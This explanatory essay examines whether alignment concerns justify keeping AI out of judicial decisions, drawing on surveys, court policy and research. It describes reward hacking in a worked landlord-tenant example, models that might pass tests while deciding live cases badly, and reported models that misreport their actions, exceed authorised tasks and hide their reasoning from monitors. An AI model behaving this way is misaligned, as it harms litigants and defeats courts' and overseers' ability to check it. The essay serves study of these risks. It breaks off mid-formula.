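# Alignment concerns about AI in judicial decisions, and whether they justify keeping AI out of legal reasoning

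## What an AI system can be asked to do in deciding a case

Judges in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find case law, summarise files and draft documents, and some private arbitration uses it to propose decisions. Most courts now use "AI" to mean a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to produce text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Researchers in AI safety worry that such systems may be misaligned, meaning that their behaviour aims at something other than what the people responsible for them intend, and that nobody can reliably foresee what they will do. A court's decision can take away someone's home or liberty, so the same worry applies to courts. Some people conclude that AI should stay out of judging, or out of legal reasoning altogether. Whether either conclusion follows depends a good deal on which part of a judge's work the system takes over.

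### The steps in deciding a case

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord for the return of a deposit. The judge has to find the relevant facts, such as what the lease required and what state the flat was in. If the two sides contradict each other about who stained the carpet, the judge assesses their credibility. The judge also has to find the law (the statute on deposits and the earlier decisions that apply it), interpret it (deciding whether "ordinary wear" includes stains) and apply it to this carpet after four years of use. The judge then chooses a remedy, which might be the whole deposit, part of it, or the deposit plus a penalty. Finally, the judge writes reasons that the losing side can read and an appeal court can review. Judges move back and forth between these steps, because the meaning of the statute determines which facts matter.

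Everyone would count interpreting and applying the law as legal reasoning. Choosing a remedy is legal reasoning too, so far as the law supplies the standard for choosing. So is writing reasons, because a judge who cannot write a justification for a result has grounds to doubt it. Finding the law is a borderline case. Typing a known citation into a database takes no legal reasoning, but recognising that a decision about a rented car bears on a rented flat takes quite a lot. Finding facts and assessing credibility mostly involve ordinary reasoning about evidence, within legal rules on proof. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland, a British politician who has sat as a part-time criminal judge, illustrates credibility with the story of King Solomon, who identified a child's mother from the way two women reacted to his threat to cut the child in half, rather than by applying a rule of law. Buckland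 adds that judging includes many small decisions that keep a trial running properly.

### Eight degrees of involvement

An AI system can enter at almost any of these steps, with more or less authority over the result. From least to most:

1. Clerical work. The Estonian Ministry of Justice, in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), listed two projects of this kind, one to transcribe hearings and one to anonymise decisions.
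2. Summary or chronology. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, feeds the filings into a tool that returns a timeline and the parties' claims, as Wu reported in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, an article for the Washington Post.
3. Research. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, asks a tool for the controlling California authorities on a subject.
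4. Testing a tentative view. One judge who answered the survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, suggested that AI might propose alternative legal conclusions after the judge and staff have reached their own.
5. Drafting after the judge has decided. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, starts from an AI draft of a ruling he has already settled on and then adds facts and case law.
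6. Recommending an outcome. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) describes Chinese judges who begin from an outcome that software recommends and then look for precedents to support it.
7. Deciding subject to appeal. The nearest working example is Estonia's order for payment, which a computer system can issue against a debtor, who may then object and have the claim heard in ordinary proceedings.
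8. Deciding finally. Two companies might agree that an AI system's ruling on a late delivery binds them, with no human review. The example is invented; the evidence on China and Estonia below documents no court that works this way.

The first five rungs are assistance, because the judge can check the output and use or reject it. The last two are delegation, because the output settles a question that the judge would otherwise have a duty to settle. A recommendation can be either, depending on what the judge does with it.

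The rungs describe what a judge asks for, which does not always match how much the tool influences the result. Buckland points out that even software that allocates cases to judges may affect outcomes, because judges differ. A chronology that leaves out one letter could do more damage than a recommendation that the judge reads and rejects. Some requests also belong on two rungs. Rodriguez told Wu that in a hypothetical age discrimination case he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to pick out statements that appear discriminatory. That looks like document review, but it also requires some working definition of what counts as discriminatory, which is a question of law.

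### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again, until it reaches a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions:

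$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here each $x_t$ is a token, and the term on the right is the probability of that token given everything before it. The software usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

The probabilities depend on a very large set of internal numbers, which training adjusts. Developers first run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the numbers to make the token that came next more probable. Then they have the model answer questions and attempt tasks, score the results (with human raters, other models or automatic checks), and adjust the numbers again to make high-scoring answers more likely. Recent systems also produce lengthy working before they answer, and many can run searches and use the results. Programmers never write the rule by which the finished model will answer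 a question about deposits.

This procedure does not require a case to exist before the model names it. A legal citation has a regular form, with two party names, a volume, a page and a year, and a model can fill in that form convincingly even when no real case fits. Training that rewards confident answers over admissions of ignorance makes this worse. The result is usually called a hallucination. One federal judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The tool's memo cited eleven cases, ten of which were fake.

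Companies that sell legal research tools reduce the problem by first searching a database of real cases and adding the results to the model's input, with links that the user can follow. This helps with invented cases but, as Jaitley and colleagues note, helps less with errors such as a wrong summary of what a real case held. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford University study in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since, and a figure that old is a poor guide to current products. Checking is still necessary. In 2025, two federal judges had to correct fabricated material in their own filings, which they traced to a clerk and an intern using AI.

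### What alignment means

A system is aligned when its behaviour aims at what the people responsible for it intend. A system can aim at something without having a wish or a plan. A thermostat aims at 20 degrees in the sense that it keeps bringing the room back to that temperature.

An engineer sets a thermostat's aim directly, but an LLM's developer rewards outputs that score well, and training strengthens whatever tendencies produced them. Those tendencies may be the intended ones, or may only have coincided with them during training. For example, if human raters slightly prefer answers that agree with their opinions, training may produce a model that tends to agree with its user when the developer wanted one that informs the user, and the scores will look good throughout. Both specification and assurance are therefore needed. Specification means stating what the system should aim at, so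 that a system that meets the statement does the job. Assurance means showing, before and during use, that the system has that aim. In a court, the intended aim is to decide according to law, which is hard to specify for reasons peculiar to law.

Misalignment means having a wrong aim, which differs from plain error. A model that invents a citation may only lack the information it needed, and a more capable model may stop making the mistake. Greater capability does not by itself correct a wrong aim, and may make it harder to notice. Buckland uses "alignment" more loosely, calling for it between human thought processes and the AI that might replace them. This is a different demand, because a system could work quite unlike a human mind and still aim at the right thing.

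### How much courts use AI now

The most useful figures come from the United States federal courts. Jaitley and colleagues, mostly researchers at Northwestern University, listed 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and drew a random sample of 502, in proportion to the size of each group. They emailed these judges a short survey in December 2025 and received 112 responses (22.3%). Judge Rodriguez, whose habits are described above, is a co-author.

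More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and about a third of the users said they used them "rarely". The most common tool was the AI research function in the legal database Westlaw, used by 38.4%, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. The 60% figure is uncertain because, on a separate question about tasks, 51% ticked a box stating that they do not use AI in their work, and fifteen of those judges had earlier reported using a listed tool. Jaitley and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to oversight, very occasional use, or both.

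The answers about tasks matter more here. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. 4.5% used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8% (two judges out of 110 responses) to "make decisions". Those two only ticked a box, so it is unclear what they meant. Jaitley and colleagues also report 10.9% for a broader category called "decision making", but this includes preparing questions for a hearing, so it is not the share of judges who let AI decide.

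Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about nine percentage points for the whole sample, which accounts only for random sampling error. Nearly four in five of the judges they contacted did not reply. Enthusiasts may have been more likely than sceptics to answer, or less likely if they preferred to keep their use of AI private. Response rates ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, of whom only six answered. The survey did not define AI. Judges also had to report on their staff, and some wrote that they did not know what their clerks were doing. The study did not include state judges, who make up most of the American judiciary.

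State courts are piloting AI tools, but very little has been measured. According to Wu, the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced in March 2026 a one-year trial of a tool that the start-up Learned Hand makes for judges, limited for now to certain civil motions. The company told him that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its product. Patterson's court in Florida is testing AI tools on both old and active cases, and his impression is that the early results are very positive. Michael Navin, who studies judicial AI use at the National Center for State Courts, told Wu that adoption is real but early. Wu found no court or vendor proposing that AI take over the judge's role.

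### Whether AI already decides cases in Estonia and China

Other countries have reportedly gone further. Mystal (2026) writes in *What Happens When "Your Honor" Is a Robot?* that Estonia uses AI judges for its version of small-claims court, and that the Chinese government claims AI decides millions of cases a year.

The Estonian claim comes from a March 2019 Wired article. The World Economic Forum repeated it that month in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), and Buckland also repeats a version of it. In February 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading and said that the public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition. Kaupo Kruusvee, chair of the Tallinn Administrative Court, has since said that Estonian courts do not use AI even to draft decisions, as ERR News reported in *Estonian court fines plaintiffs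 over false AI-generated claims*.

Estonia does automate the order for payment, a fast procedure for debts that the debtor does not seriously dispute. In 2022 the ministry said that about half of all civil cases went through this procedure and that it planned to automate it, a plan it described separately from its AI projects. The system may now issue orders itself once it has verified that the conditions in the statute are met. Even a procedure this simple can miss a question that needs a judge. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that the procedure is limited to claims of up to €8,000, and that judges came to regard it as unsuitable for consumer credit after a large number of claims revealed lenders who ignored the principles of responsible lending.

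Practice in China is harder to establish. The Supreme People's Court, the country's top court, bars AI from making a judicial decision in place of the judge, however far the technology advances, and allows AI results only as a supplementary reference (*Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an assistive role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). A ban is weak evidence of practice, particularly when it comes from the institution whose practice is in doubt, but outside accounts mostly agree with it. The China Story's *Smart Courts* explains that the judge still adjudicates in these heavily digitised courts, and that applications which decide without human interference are "still limited",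 though this leaves open that some exist. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes the technology company Alibaba's "AI assistant judge" as a system to help judges. Some of the confusion may come from China's internet courts, which hold their proceedings online but do not need an AI judge to do so.

The stronger claim about China is that AI influences judges' decisions. *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* (Chen) reports the Supreme People's Court's statement that AI has a role in every verdict, through a system that reaches every working judge's desk and recommends laws to apply. The court's 2022 policy supports software that warns when a decision departs from the usual standard, and the European Chinese Law Research Hub argues that such alerts discourage judges from nuanced reasoning. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) describes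 a system in Shanghai that suggests whether to detain a suspect, though it is used by prosecutors rather than judges. This evidence places Chinese courts on the sixth rung, where software makes a recommendation and a judge signs the decision. If a judge risks an alert by departing from the recommendation, the formal rule that the output is only a reference may offer little protection.

### Deciding cases and taking part in legal reasoning

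Whether AI may decide cases is a separate question from whether it may take any part in legal reasoning, though people who argue about AI in court often treat the two as one. A system that searches for a precedent against the judge's provisional view takes part in legal reasoning without deciding anything. Estonia's payment system issues binding orders but does hardly any legal reasoning. An argument that AI must not decide cases therefore doesn't rule out Jessner's research tool, unless it also shows that the research ends up settling the case, or that a misaligned system does harm even when a judge checks its work.

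## What misalignment means when the task is judging

A judging system is misaligned only if its behaviour departs from the law because of what it aims at, and the departure persists from case to case. People sometimes use the word for any bad output from a machine, but courts need the narrower meaning because they already have ways of dealing with most bad outputs.

We can investigate a system's aim by changing the facts of a case and seeing which changes alter its rulings. For example, two deposit disputes might have the same lease, stained carpet and evidence, but the landlord in one is a company with staff lawyers and in the other a retired teacher who has never been to court. The law treats the two landlords alike. If the system rules for the company and against the teacher across hundreds of such pairs, something other than the law is influencing its rulings, perhaps the likelihood of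 an appeal. The same system may still get the clearest cases right every time, since a higher court would overturn a plainly wrong ruling, so a good record in those cases is weak evidence about its aim.

### Four problems that people confuse with misalignment

The most familiar kind of failure is a one-off mistake. Suppose the system reads "3/11" on a tenant's letter as 11 March when the tenant meant 3 November, and rejects the claim as too late. The remedy is to correct the order, on appeal if necessary. The system could misread every date in that format and still have the right aim, because telling it which format the letter uses would solve the problem. By contrast, a system that aimed to avoid appeals would use better information to avoid them more reliably.

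A clerk can catch an invented citation in a draft order by looking up every case and reading what the court held. Sometimes, though, the invention is a symptom of misalignment. If the developer's training rewarded drafts that looked well supported, the system may have learned to make drafts look that way. A citation check would then push it towards citing real cases and overstating their strength, and a clerk who only confirmed that each case exists would find nothing wrong.

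COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a well-known example of bias inherited from data in American courts. White people benefited more from it than black people did. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, explains that this can happen even if the software ignores race, because apparently neutral facts such as a postcode or a poor credit rating often reflect earlier discrimination. The remedy is to measure results for each group and change the data or how the system uses it. Winter thinks this can work, and cites a bail algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues trained on data from 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City. In simulations, it cut missed court dates and re-arrests by at least 14.4% without jailing more people, and also reduced racial disparities.

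Bias becomes misalignment when the data record something other than what the court wants to know. A court may want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show who was arrested. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a system will treat that group worse as it gets better at predicting arrests. Fixing this requires changing what the system predicts rather than collecting more arrest records.

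Unpredictability is a separate problem from misalignment. If a clerk uploads the same file on Monday and Tuesday, the tenant might win one day and lose the other. One remedy is to turn off the randomness in how the software picks tokens, although a small change in how the clerk words the facts might still change the result. Another is to run each file several times and send it to a judge if the results differ. Neither remedy changes what the system aims to do. A system that always favours landlords in close cases is predictable but misaligned, and one that aims to follow the law may still vary when the law supports either side.

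### Artificial judges as an alignment problem

None of these remedies gives a system the right aim or shows that it has one. In *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023) argue that anyone who wants to bring artificial judges into the legal system should start from that problem. They use "advanced artificial judicial intelligence" to mean a possible future technology, which Winter had defined in 2022 as a system that matches or surpasses human decision-making in every domain relevant to judging, but not necessarily in others. Winter thought at the time that this was significantly beyond the state of the art, but that judgement is now dated because AI has progressed. The problem also applies to weaker systems, since a system can have a wrong aim without matching a judge at everything.

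Much of the debate about AI in courts concerns why a system should respect particular values, such as fairness and nondiscrimination. Winter and colleagues ask how to align a system with goals and values in general, because a legal system that has agreed on nondiscrimination still has to get the machine to pursue it reliably. They take two considerations from AI safety research, specification and assurance, that they think the legal debate has neglected, and they suggest that courts adopt mechanisms for both as their use of AI progresses. They offer these as examples of what lawyers and philosophers can learn from AI safety, not as a complete list. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides the general problem in much the same way.

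Specification and assurance can fail separately. A developer may specify the wrong aim and build a system that pursues it faithfully, or specify the right one but build a system that pursues something else. Testing whether a system aims at the law also raises the question of which values to choose, because the tester needs some view of what the law requires.

A judge's aim has to be specified for cases that nobody has seen yet. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, points out that alignment shares this difficulty with jurisprudence, the study of how judges should decide. The techniques Caputo discusses would each specify the aim differently. In training on human ratings, lawyers could rate sample judgments, but they might favour the ones that read well. In Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic trains a model on written principles, some of them drawn from the Universal Declaration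 of Human Rights. A court could write "give the statute its ordinary meaning", but the system would then have to interpret that instruction as well as the statute. A developer can also supply decided examples, but the system then needs a way to tell which ones resemble the new case.

*Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, argues that stating the intended values openly allows others, such as clinicians and regulators, to challenge them. This is also an important advantage in court. A losing tenant's lawyer can argue on appeal that a written principle misstates the law, but cannot make that argument about an aim that exists only in a model's internal numbers. However, writing a principle down does not prove that training instilled it.

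### How a sensible target can favour landlords

Specification can fail without anyone intending harm. In a hypothetical case, a court wants a system for small claims between landlords and tenants, and its developer needs a measure of good judging. Reversals on appeal seem a reasonable choice, because the court already counts them and each one means that a more senior judge found an error. The developer therefore trains the system to minimise reversals.

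In this court, landlords appeal 20% of the cases they lose and tenants appeal 2%, perhaps because more landlords have lawyers. Close cases could reasonably go either way, and 30% of appeals in them succeed, whoever brings the appeal. Suppose the system hears 100 close cases. If it always rules for the tenant, landlords bring 20 appeals and win 6. If it always rules for the landlord, tenants bring 2 appeals and win, on average, 0.6. Where $q$ is the share of the cases that the system gives to tenants, the expected number of reversals is

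$$R(q)=100\,[\,q\times 0.20\times 0.30+(1-q)\times 0.02\times 0.30\,]=0.6+5.4q$$

Every additional ruling for a tenant raises the total, so training pushes $q$ towards zero. To reach zero, the system only has to learn which party is the landlord, and every file contains that information. Nobody asked for a system that favours landlords, but that is exactly what the developer rewarded, even though the data are accurate.

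The effect also occurs in cases that are not close. Let $a$ be the chance that a landlord's appeal would succeed and $b$ the chance that a tenant's would. Ruling for the landlord leads to fewer expected reversals whenever $0.02b$ is less than $0.20a$, that is, whenever $b$ is less than ten times $a$. Suppose the tenant has a much stronger case, so that a landlord's appeal would succeed 9% of the time and a tenant's 80%. Ruling for the tenant leads to 0.018 expected reversals and ruling for the landlord leads to 0.016, so the system rules for the landlord, even though an appeal court would probably disagree if the tenant appealed.

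The obvious repair is to count each reversal won by a tenant ten times, to make up for the lower appeal rate, but this corrects the problem only on average. Suppose that one tenant in five has a legal aid lawyer and appeals 6% of losses, while the others appeal 1%, so the average is still 2%. In a close case, a ruling against a landlord now carries an expected penalty of 0.06, compared with 0.18 for a ruling against a tenant with a lawyer and 0.03 for a ruling against a tenant without one. The repaired system therefore favours tenants with lawyers over landlords, and landlords over tenants without lawyers.

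AI researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, argues that developers currently find and block these exploits by hand, and that this will eventually fail because more powerful optimisation keeps producing new ones as long as the reward itself is incorrect. This argument is about a trend and doesn't show that every AI system used in court would go wrong, but it does suggest that a more capable system would be worse for the tenants here, since it could estimate from the file how likely each person was to appeal.

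A human judge whose promotion depended on their reversal rate would face the same incentive. But most judges also have training, colleagues and a sense of duty that counteract it, while the system in the example is guided only by its score.

### Checking what a system aims at

Appeals are the usual check on a judge, but in this court they would reveal very little, because landlords win nearly all the close cases and 98% of the tenants who lose never appeal. The court's statistics would show fewer reversals, which would look like an improvement. Showing that the AI is aligned therefore requires evidence that doesn't depend on who complains.

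One source is a random sample of decisions for experienced judges to review, whether or not anyone appealed. Reading them one at a time may not be enough, because each ruling for the landlord in a close case is defensible and a tilt appears only in the total. If close cases ought to divide evenly, five in a row would go to landlords by chance about once in 32 samples, and twenty in a row about once in a million. Reviewers could therefore easily miss a tilt in five close cases that would be obvious in twenty. But the even split is a weak assumption, because landlords might have the better argument more often.

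Matched files avoid that assumption. A tester takes one dispute, changes a detail that should have no legal effect, such as whether the tenant has a lawyer, and compares the rulings. The tester has to guess which wrong aims are likely, because a test that varies the tenant's nationality won't expose a system whose rulings depend on whether the tenant has legal aid. A vendor may look less hard for faults in its own product than a court-appointed tester would. A capable system that could distinguish test files from live ones might also pass the test and still decide real cases badly. Testing therefore has to continue while the system is in use and start again whenever the vendor updates the model.

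The system's written reasons are weaker evidence of how it reached a ruling than they appear. It could explain a ruling fluently in terms of ordinary wear and tear when it had based that ruling on the odds of an appeal. Winter makes the same point about human judges, whose explanations can provide a basis for appeal but do not necessarily reveal the thinking that produced the decision.

### Whether law supplies the target

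All of this assumes that someone can state what the system should have aimed at instead of reversals. "Decide according to law" is not a sufficient answer when the sources of law conflict. Suppose a statute orders a landlord who keeps a deposit for more than thirty days to pay the tenant double. The thirtieth day is a public holiday, the banks are shut, and the money arrives on the thirty-first. The text requires the landlord to pay double. An appeal court has held that a tenant whose rent falls due on a public holiday may pay the next day, and this precedent excuses the landlord if deposits are enough like rent. The legislature wanted to stop landlords from holding on to deposits, which this landlord did not do, but it may also have wanted a fixed deadline that left no room for argument. The judge might think it fairest for the landlord to pay the tenant's hotel bill for the extra night,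 which neither the statute nor the precedent provides for.

A developer who trains a system to follow the text has taken a side in an old dispute about what law is. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, sides with the text and argues that anyone who agrees should welcome machine judges. Winter stresses how uncertain the choice is and calls this jurisprudential uncertainty. It is a form of normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if we knew all the facts.

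One way to try to avoid the choice is to train a system to predict what human judges would do. Winter connects this idea with Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who described the law as nothing more than prophecies of what courts will do. Prediction gives a developer a measurable target, but it copies whatever judges get wrong, including any tendency to favour parties with lawyers. It also requires human judges to keep deciding cases, because a system that replaced them would have only its own rulings to predict. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* adds the objection that predicting a good judge's decisions from correlations is not the same as deciding on legal reasons. This hardly matters for a tool that only tells a judge how colleagues have ruled, but it matters more if the prediction becomes the ruling.

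Caputo offers the most developed comparison between law and AI alignment. A judge looks for patterns in statutes and precedents and extends them to new cases, and a model does something similar with its training data. When the patterns can be extended in more than one way, the judge chooses by considerations such as justice or policy, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described as striking a balance between competing interests. Alignment researchers try to give models principles for making the same kind of choice. Both fields then have to ask whose values should guide it. Caputo concludes that models are more like judges than like aids to judges, because they interpret language and choose between possible courses of action.

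Precedent differs from training data in a way that matters for courts. As Caputo notes, precedent can require judges to follow decisions they disagree with, so its force comes from authority. Training data influence a model mainly through patterns, and a hundred old decisions may leave a stronger pattern than the single recent one that overruled them. A model can learn what overruling means, and often will, but training it to predict the next token doesn't guarantee this. Someone has to specify that the newer decision counts for more and check that the system treats it that way.

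Caputo's comparison also suggests that law is not a ready-made answer to the problem of specification. By his account, legal theorists spent most of the last century asking how to bind powerful decision-makers in situations that lawmakers did not foresee, and they produced several serious answers but no agreement. Researchers who bring law into alignment bring in that disagreement too.

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) is more hopeful about law and alignment. It draws on theories in which law solves the problem over time. A democratic authority issues a general rule, and applying it to particular cases gradually gives it specific content. People can then agree on what a rule means in practice while still disagreeing about values. In the holiday case, the first judge's ruling would settle the point for later landlords, unless a higher court changed it. This describes well how law copes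 with vagueness, but an AI system that joined the procedure would still need some other way to decide the first such case. The procedure also works partly because different judges try different readings before a higher court chooses between them. If one system heard every deposit claim, its first reading might be the only one anybody tried.

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes a "law-first" approach to aligning AI in general. It contrasts this with the view of earlier writers who saw law as a constraint imposed from above, like an umpire who calls foul when an AI system breaks a rule. The umpire model may suit a shopping assistant, but it is too weak for a judge, who must try to decide each case as the law requires as well as avoid breaking rules. The system that favours landlords in close cases can do so without breaking a rule in any single case.

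Law therefore supplies much of the standard for judging whether a system is aligned. Where the text, the precedents and the purpose all support the same result, as they do for a tenant who left the flat spotless and never got the deposit back, a developer can specify that result and a tester can check for it. Elsewhere, law narrows the range of acceptable answers and determines who may choose between them, and the rest is interpretation. Human judges work under the same uncertainty, and nobody calls a judge misaligned for preferring purpose to text. A system that reads the deadline strictly because it gives weight to the wording may just disagree with its critics, but one that does so because this tenant is unlikely to appeal is misaligned, even if it issues the same order. The wider the range of acceptable answers, the more a wrong aim can influence the result without anyone being able to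 identify a wrong ruling.

### Whose aims a vendor's model serves

Courts rarely build these systems themselves. They typically buy software from one company that runs on an LLM from another. Kolt and colleagues observe that most alignment techniques train models to follow policies that companies have written. Such a policy may be decent and still have little to do with deciding cases according to law. A rule to avoid distressing content, for instance, could lead a model to soften the evidence when it summarizes an assault case.

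The vendor also has its own aims. Suppose a company trains its drafting tool on which drafts judges accept with the fewest changes, and the tool learns to agree with judges, as a model can when its raters prefer agreement. The tool is aligned with the company's intention to please its customers, but not with the court's, because the judge wanted a draft that would expose a weak argument. This can happen without bad faith at the company, and judges who are satisfied with the drafts would be the least likely to notice.

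To detect a mismatch like this, a court needs to know what the vendor rewarded in training. According to Winter, courts in more than twenty American jurisdictions use COMPAS for bail and sentencing decisions, yet its algorithm is a trade secret, so a defendant cannot understand or challenge a flaw in its design. Courts could refuse to buy on those terms and instead require the vendor by contract to disclose what it trained the system to do, let the court test the system on its own matched files, and give notice before changing the model. Disclosure would still be incomplete for an LLM, since even its developer cannot determine the system's aim from its internal numbers.

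Public ownership would remove the commercial motive, but a government that builds an AI judge can also choose its aim, and the government is often a party in court. In a tax appeal, for example, a system could be well aligned with the ministry that commissioned it and still be useless to the taxpayer. Winter fears that replacing human judges would weaken the judiciary's democratic legitimacy, and that legislatures would respond by leaving the courts less and less discretion until they lost their independence, though he calls this outcome highly uncertain.

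## The argument that AI systems which may be misaligned should not decide cases

A court cannot read an AI system's aim off its internal numbers, and it may not be able to infer the aim from rulings that each look defensible. The most cautious response is to keep such a system from deciding anything. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Judicial decisions are coercive and hard to undo.
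2. An AI system may aim at something other than deciding according to law.
3. Present tests cannot show that it does not.
4. A defect in one model repeats in every case the model decides, and appeals may miss it.
5. Nobody should entrust power of this kind to a decision-maker when they cannot rule out such a defect.

If all five premises hold, AI systems should not decide cases. Writers who worry about AI in court tend to defend one or two of them, and several draw a milder conclusion. Evidence about courts and models can strengthen or weaken the first four. The fifth is a principle about power, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on how strictly one reads that principle.

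### How hard a ruling is to undo

Court rulings are coercive, since bailiffs and prisons enforce them. Some are harder to undo than others. If a court wrongly lets a landlord keep a €900 deposit, an appeal court can order the landlord to repay it with interest. But a family that is evicted and later wins its appeal cannot move back in if someone else now lives in the flat, and no court can give back six months spent in prison. Courts can suspend an order until the appeal is over, though this only helps people who appeal. A wrong interpretation of the law can also affect other cases, because later judges may follow it.

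The argument is therefore strongest for evictions, detention and child custody, and weakest for small money claims. Anyone who wants to exclude AI from all of these cases needs a further reason for the small claims, such as how many there are.

### Evidence that current models have wrong aims

Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that an LLM's answers may be biased towards the interests of the company that made it, and that outsiders would struggle to prove this. They have in mind judges such as Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who consulted LLMs on whether "landscaping" covers the installation of an in-ground trampoline. In one of their examples, observers discovered that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.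 The company's head of engineering blamed an unnamed employee and said xAI had reversed the change. Curl and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini for existing laws that could inspire one aimed at companies like OpenAI. It refused, but answered the same question about Anthropic, a competitor.

These examples show that a company can bias its product, but neither involves a biased reading of a statute or contract. The o3-mini result comes from a single line of questioning, and the model is now old. Grok 3 did what someone at its developer told it to do, so it would be misaligned from a court's point of view even though the developer had not lost control of it.

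Failures of control have since become easier to find. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had also improved, in that it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. This fits the earlier point that greater capability does not by itself correct a wrong aim. Neither report gives a rate, so the model may have misreported its actions in one test in ten or one in ten thousand.

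The allegation most relevant to a court is that a model's stated reasoning may not match what produced its answer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported it for the news site Axios in November 2026, citing more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's account of the story, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some internal models concealed how they arrived at their answers or gave misleading explanations that would satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and the account contains no measurements, but it is roughly consistent with what OpenAI has said publicly. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reported the company's view that the industry has not solved these problems well enough to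 keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

A delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 is weaker evidence. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company postponed a model's release and limited staff use of it because, without better safeguards, people were more likely to misuse the model and it was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* instead describes a delay in training, partly to improve alignment. The accounts conflict, and neither mentions a failed alignment test.

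Together, these reports make it hard to deny that a current model may have a wrong aim. But none of them gives the probability that a model used to decide deposit disputes would aim at something other than the law.

### What carries over to a model that reads a case file

Most of this evidence comes from agents, which are AI systems that plan, use software tools and carry out tasks in many steps. Nearly all the incidents that KTVU lists from the summer and autumn of 2026 involve hacking, often during tests of cybersecurity skills. A model that receives a file about a stained carpet and returns a ruling has no network to break into. An agent may also work for hours on a difficult task, which leaves more room for unapproved shortcuts than a modest ruling that takes minutes.

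Misreporting carries over to court much better, because a model can do it without tools. A model that falsely tells a programmer that it ran every check could also falsely tell a judge that it had read every exhibit. Misleading explanations would do more damage in court than in most workplaces. A programmer can run the code and ignore the model's account of it, but an appeal court relies heavily on the written reasons. If those reasons leave out what produced the ruling, the appeal judges may be reviewing an argument that played no part in it.

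An AI system could also go beyond its authorised task in court. For example, a court might let its system search the court's own records for precedents, and the system might also open the tenant's file from an unrelated eviction five years ago. Judges normally have to decide on evidence that the parties have had a chance to answer, but here the tenant could lose because of a document that neither side mentioned, even if the system never left the court's network. A court can prevent this by giving the model only the current case file, but that makes the model less useful for research.

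The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim about a case-reading model than about an agent. It gives good reason to distrust the model's account of its own work, but much less reason to expect the model to pursue its own goals.

### How much tests can establish

Curl and colleagues argue that a subtle slant is far easier to introduce than to detect, and that third parties cannot independently verify AI companies' claims about their models' values. Winter and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose that courts adopt assurance mechanisms, which implies that they expect some of them to work.

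The main reply to the claim that tests cannot help is that a court can test a model on pairs of matched files, which is impossible with a human judge who remembers the first file. The model can also process thousands of pairs, and people need to review only those where the rulings differ.

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt, and simple statistics show how much. If a tester runs $n$ randomly chosen pairs and finds no fault, the true rate of faults could still be as high as the value of $p$ for which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

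$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

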